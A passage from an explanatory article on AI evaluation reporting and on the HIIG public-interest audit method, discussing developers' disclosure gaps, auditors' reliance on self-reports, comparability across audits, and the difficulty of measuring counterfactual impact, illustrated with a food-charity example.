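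| Financial costs | 0.54 | Estimate, unless the developer discloses them |
| Privacy | 0.28 | Run some tests, though reliable methods are scarce |
| Labour of data workers and content moderators | 0.12 | Very little without the developer's records |

Labour came last by a wide margin. Only about 15 of the 186 reports mentioned it, and outsiders hardly covered it either. So evaluations of models rarely mention the people who help make them by filtering violent material out of the training data.

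Environmental reporting has become worse. The average score fell from about 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in the first nine months of 2025. A change in the mix of developers could explain part of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found that individual companies were reporting in less detail. Meta, for example, reported thoroughly on bias for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the latest. One interviewee at a company called the environment "a touchy subject" on which firms would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business figures or are required by regulation.

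These scores measure how much developers report, so a detailed account of a poor test can still earn a 3. Reuel and colleagues chose to score reporting because nobody can judge the quality of an evaluation without a description of it. They suggest standard reporting templates, legal protection for developers who report in good faith, and more money and access for outside evaluators.

An auditor of a small project that runs on a rented model may have to rate its energy use or labour conditions as "unknown". Marking the project down because its supplier doesn't disclose this information seems harsh, though the team could have chosen a supplier that discloses more. Züger and colleagues want teams to consider working conditions over the whole life of an AI system, which at least obliges a team to ask about them.

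### What the auditors cannot see

HIIG's auditors get most of their information from the people they are auditing. Participation is voluntary, and HIIG's *Call for Projects* from October 2026 offers organisations independent feedback, time for reflection and an overview of their own system's technical details. Conscientious teams have good reason to apply, but a team with something to hide can stay away. The results will therefore be weak evidence about "AI for good" projects in general, even after the 15 audits HIIG plans.

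A willing team can also be wrong about its own project. It may describe a complaints procedure in good faith without knowing that users have never found it. The auditors compare the team's answers with documents and expert briefings, and Züger and colleagues would have them interview users and affected people only when a case needs it. These interviews should be standard for any system that affects the public, because a team is poorly placed to judge whether its own consultation was meaningful. Züger and colleagues also plan experiments on models and data where projects allow it. For example, auditors could test a claim-finding tool by inserting the same false claim into recordings with different accents and checking where the tool misses it.

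Audits are also difficult to compare. Züger and colleagues found that even two projects with similar democratic aims needed different questions. They reply that most questions stay the same, that auditors apply the same criteria to every project, and that a rigid questionnaire would produce less useful answers. They also plan to describe the best and worst case for each rating, which would help different auditors choose the same colour. Their reply is fairly convincing for two audits that use the same catalogue. But HIIG revises the method after each case, and a project rated on 32 criteria is hard to compare with one rated on 25. Re-rating the early cases once the method is stable would solve much of this.

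Züger and colleagues' method deliberately provides no certification label or check of legal compliance, because they regard the law as a minimum and want to inform debate about what lies above it. They also don't believe that being in the public interest is a status an auditor can confirm. This makes the method less useful to a city choosing which product to buy, but a company could keep advertising a label long after its system had changed. The researchers accept the criticism that audits often remain academic exercises. They hope to give theirs practical effect by making recommendations to each project, producing results that non-specialists can read, and training other auditors.

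None of these replies deals with the hardest problem, which is to establish what would have happened without the system. Suppose the food charity collected 48 tonnes in the year before it had the program, and its manager credits the software with the increase to 60. Over the same period, a similar charity in the next town, with no software, went from 40 tonnes to 48 because supermarkets had started giving more away. At that rate of growth, the first charity would have reached 57.6 tonnes anyway, so the program explains only about 2.4 tonnes of the increase. The manager could answer all 218 questions truthfully without making this comparison.

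The project may also have effects outside itself. If supermarkets order more freely because the charity will take the leftovers, it could collect more food while total waste rises. Züger told Döbereiner that such rebound effects can be seen only in retrospect, through an evaluation broader than a single audit.

Most small charities can't run a controlled comparison like the one at Penda's clinics, and it would be unreasonable to expect one from every project. But a team can often run a simpler comparison at little cost. The food charity could give the program to half its drivers, chosen by lot, for three months while the others plan their routes as before. An auditor could recommend this if the program hasn't yet reached every van.
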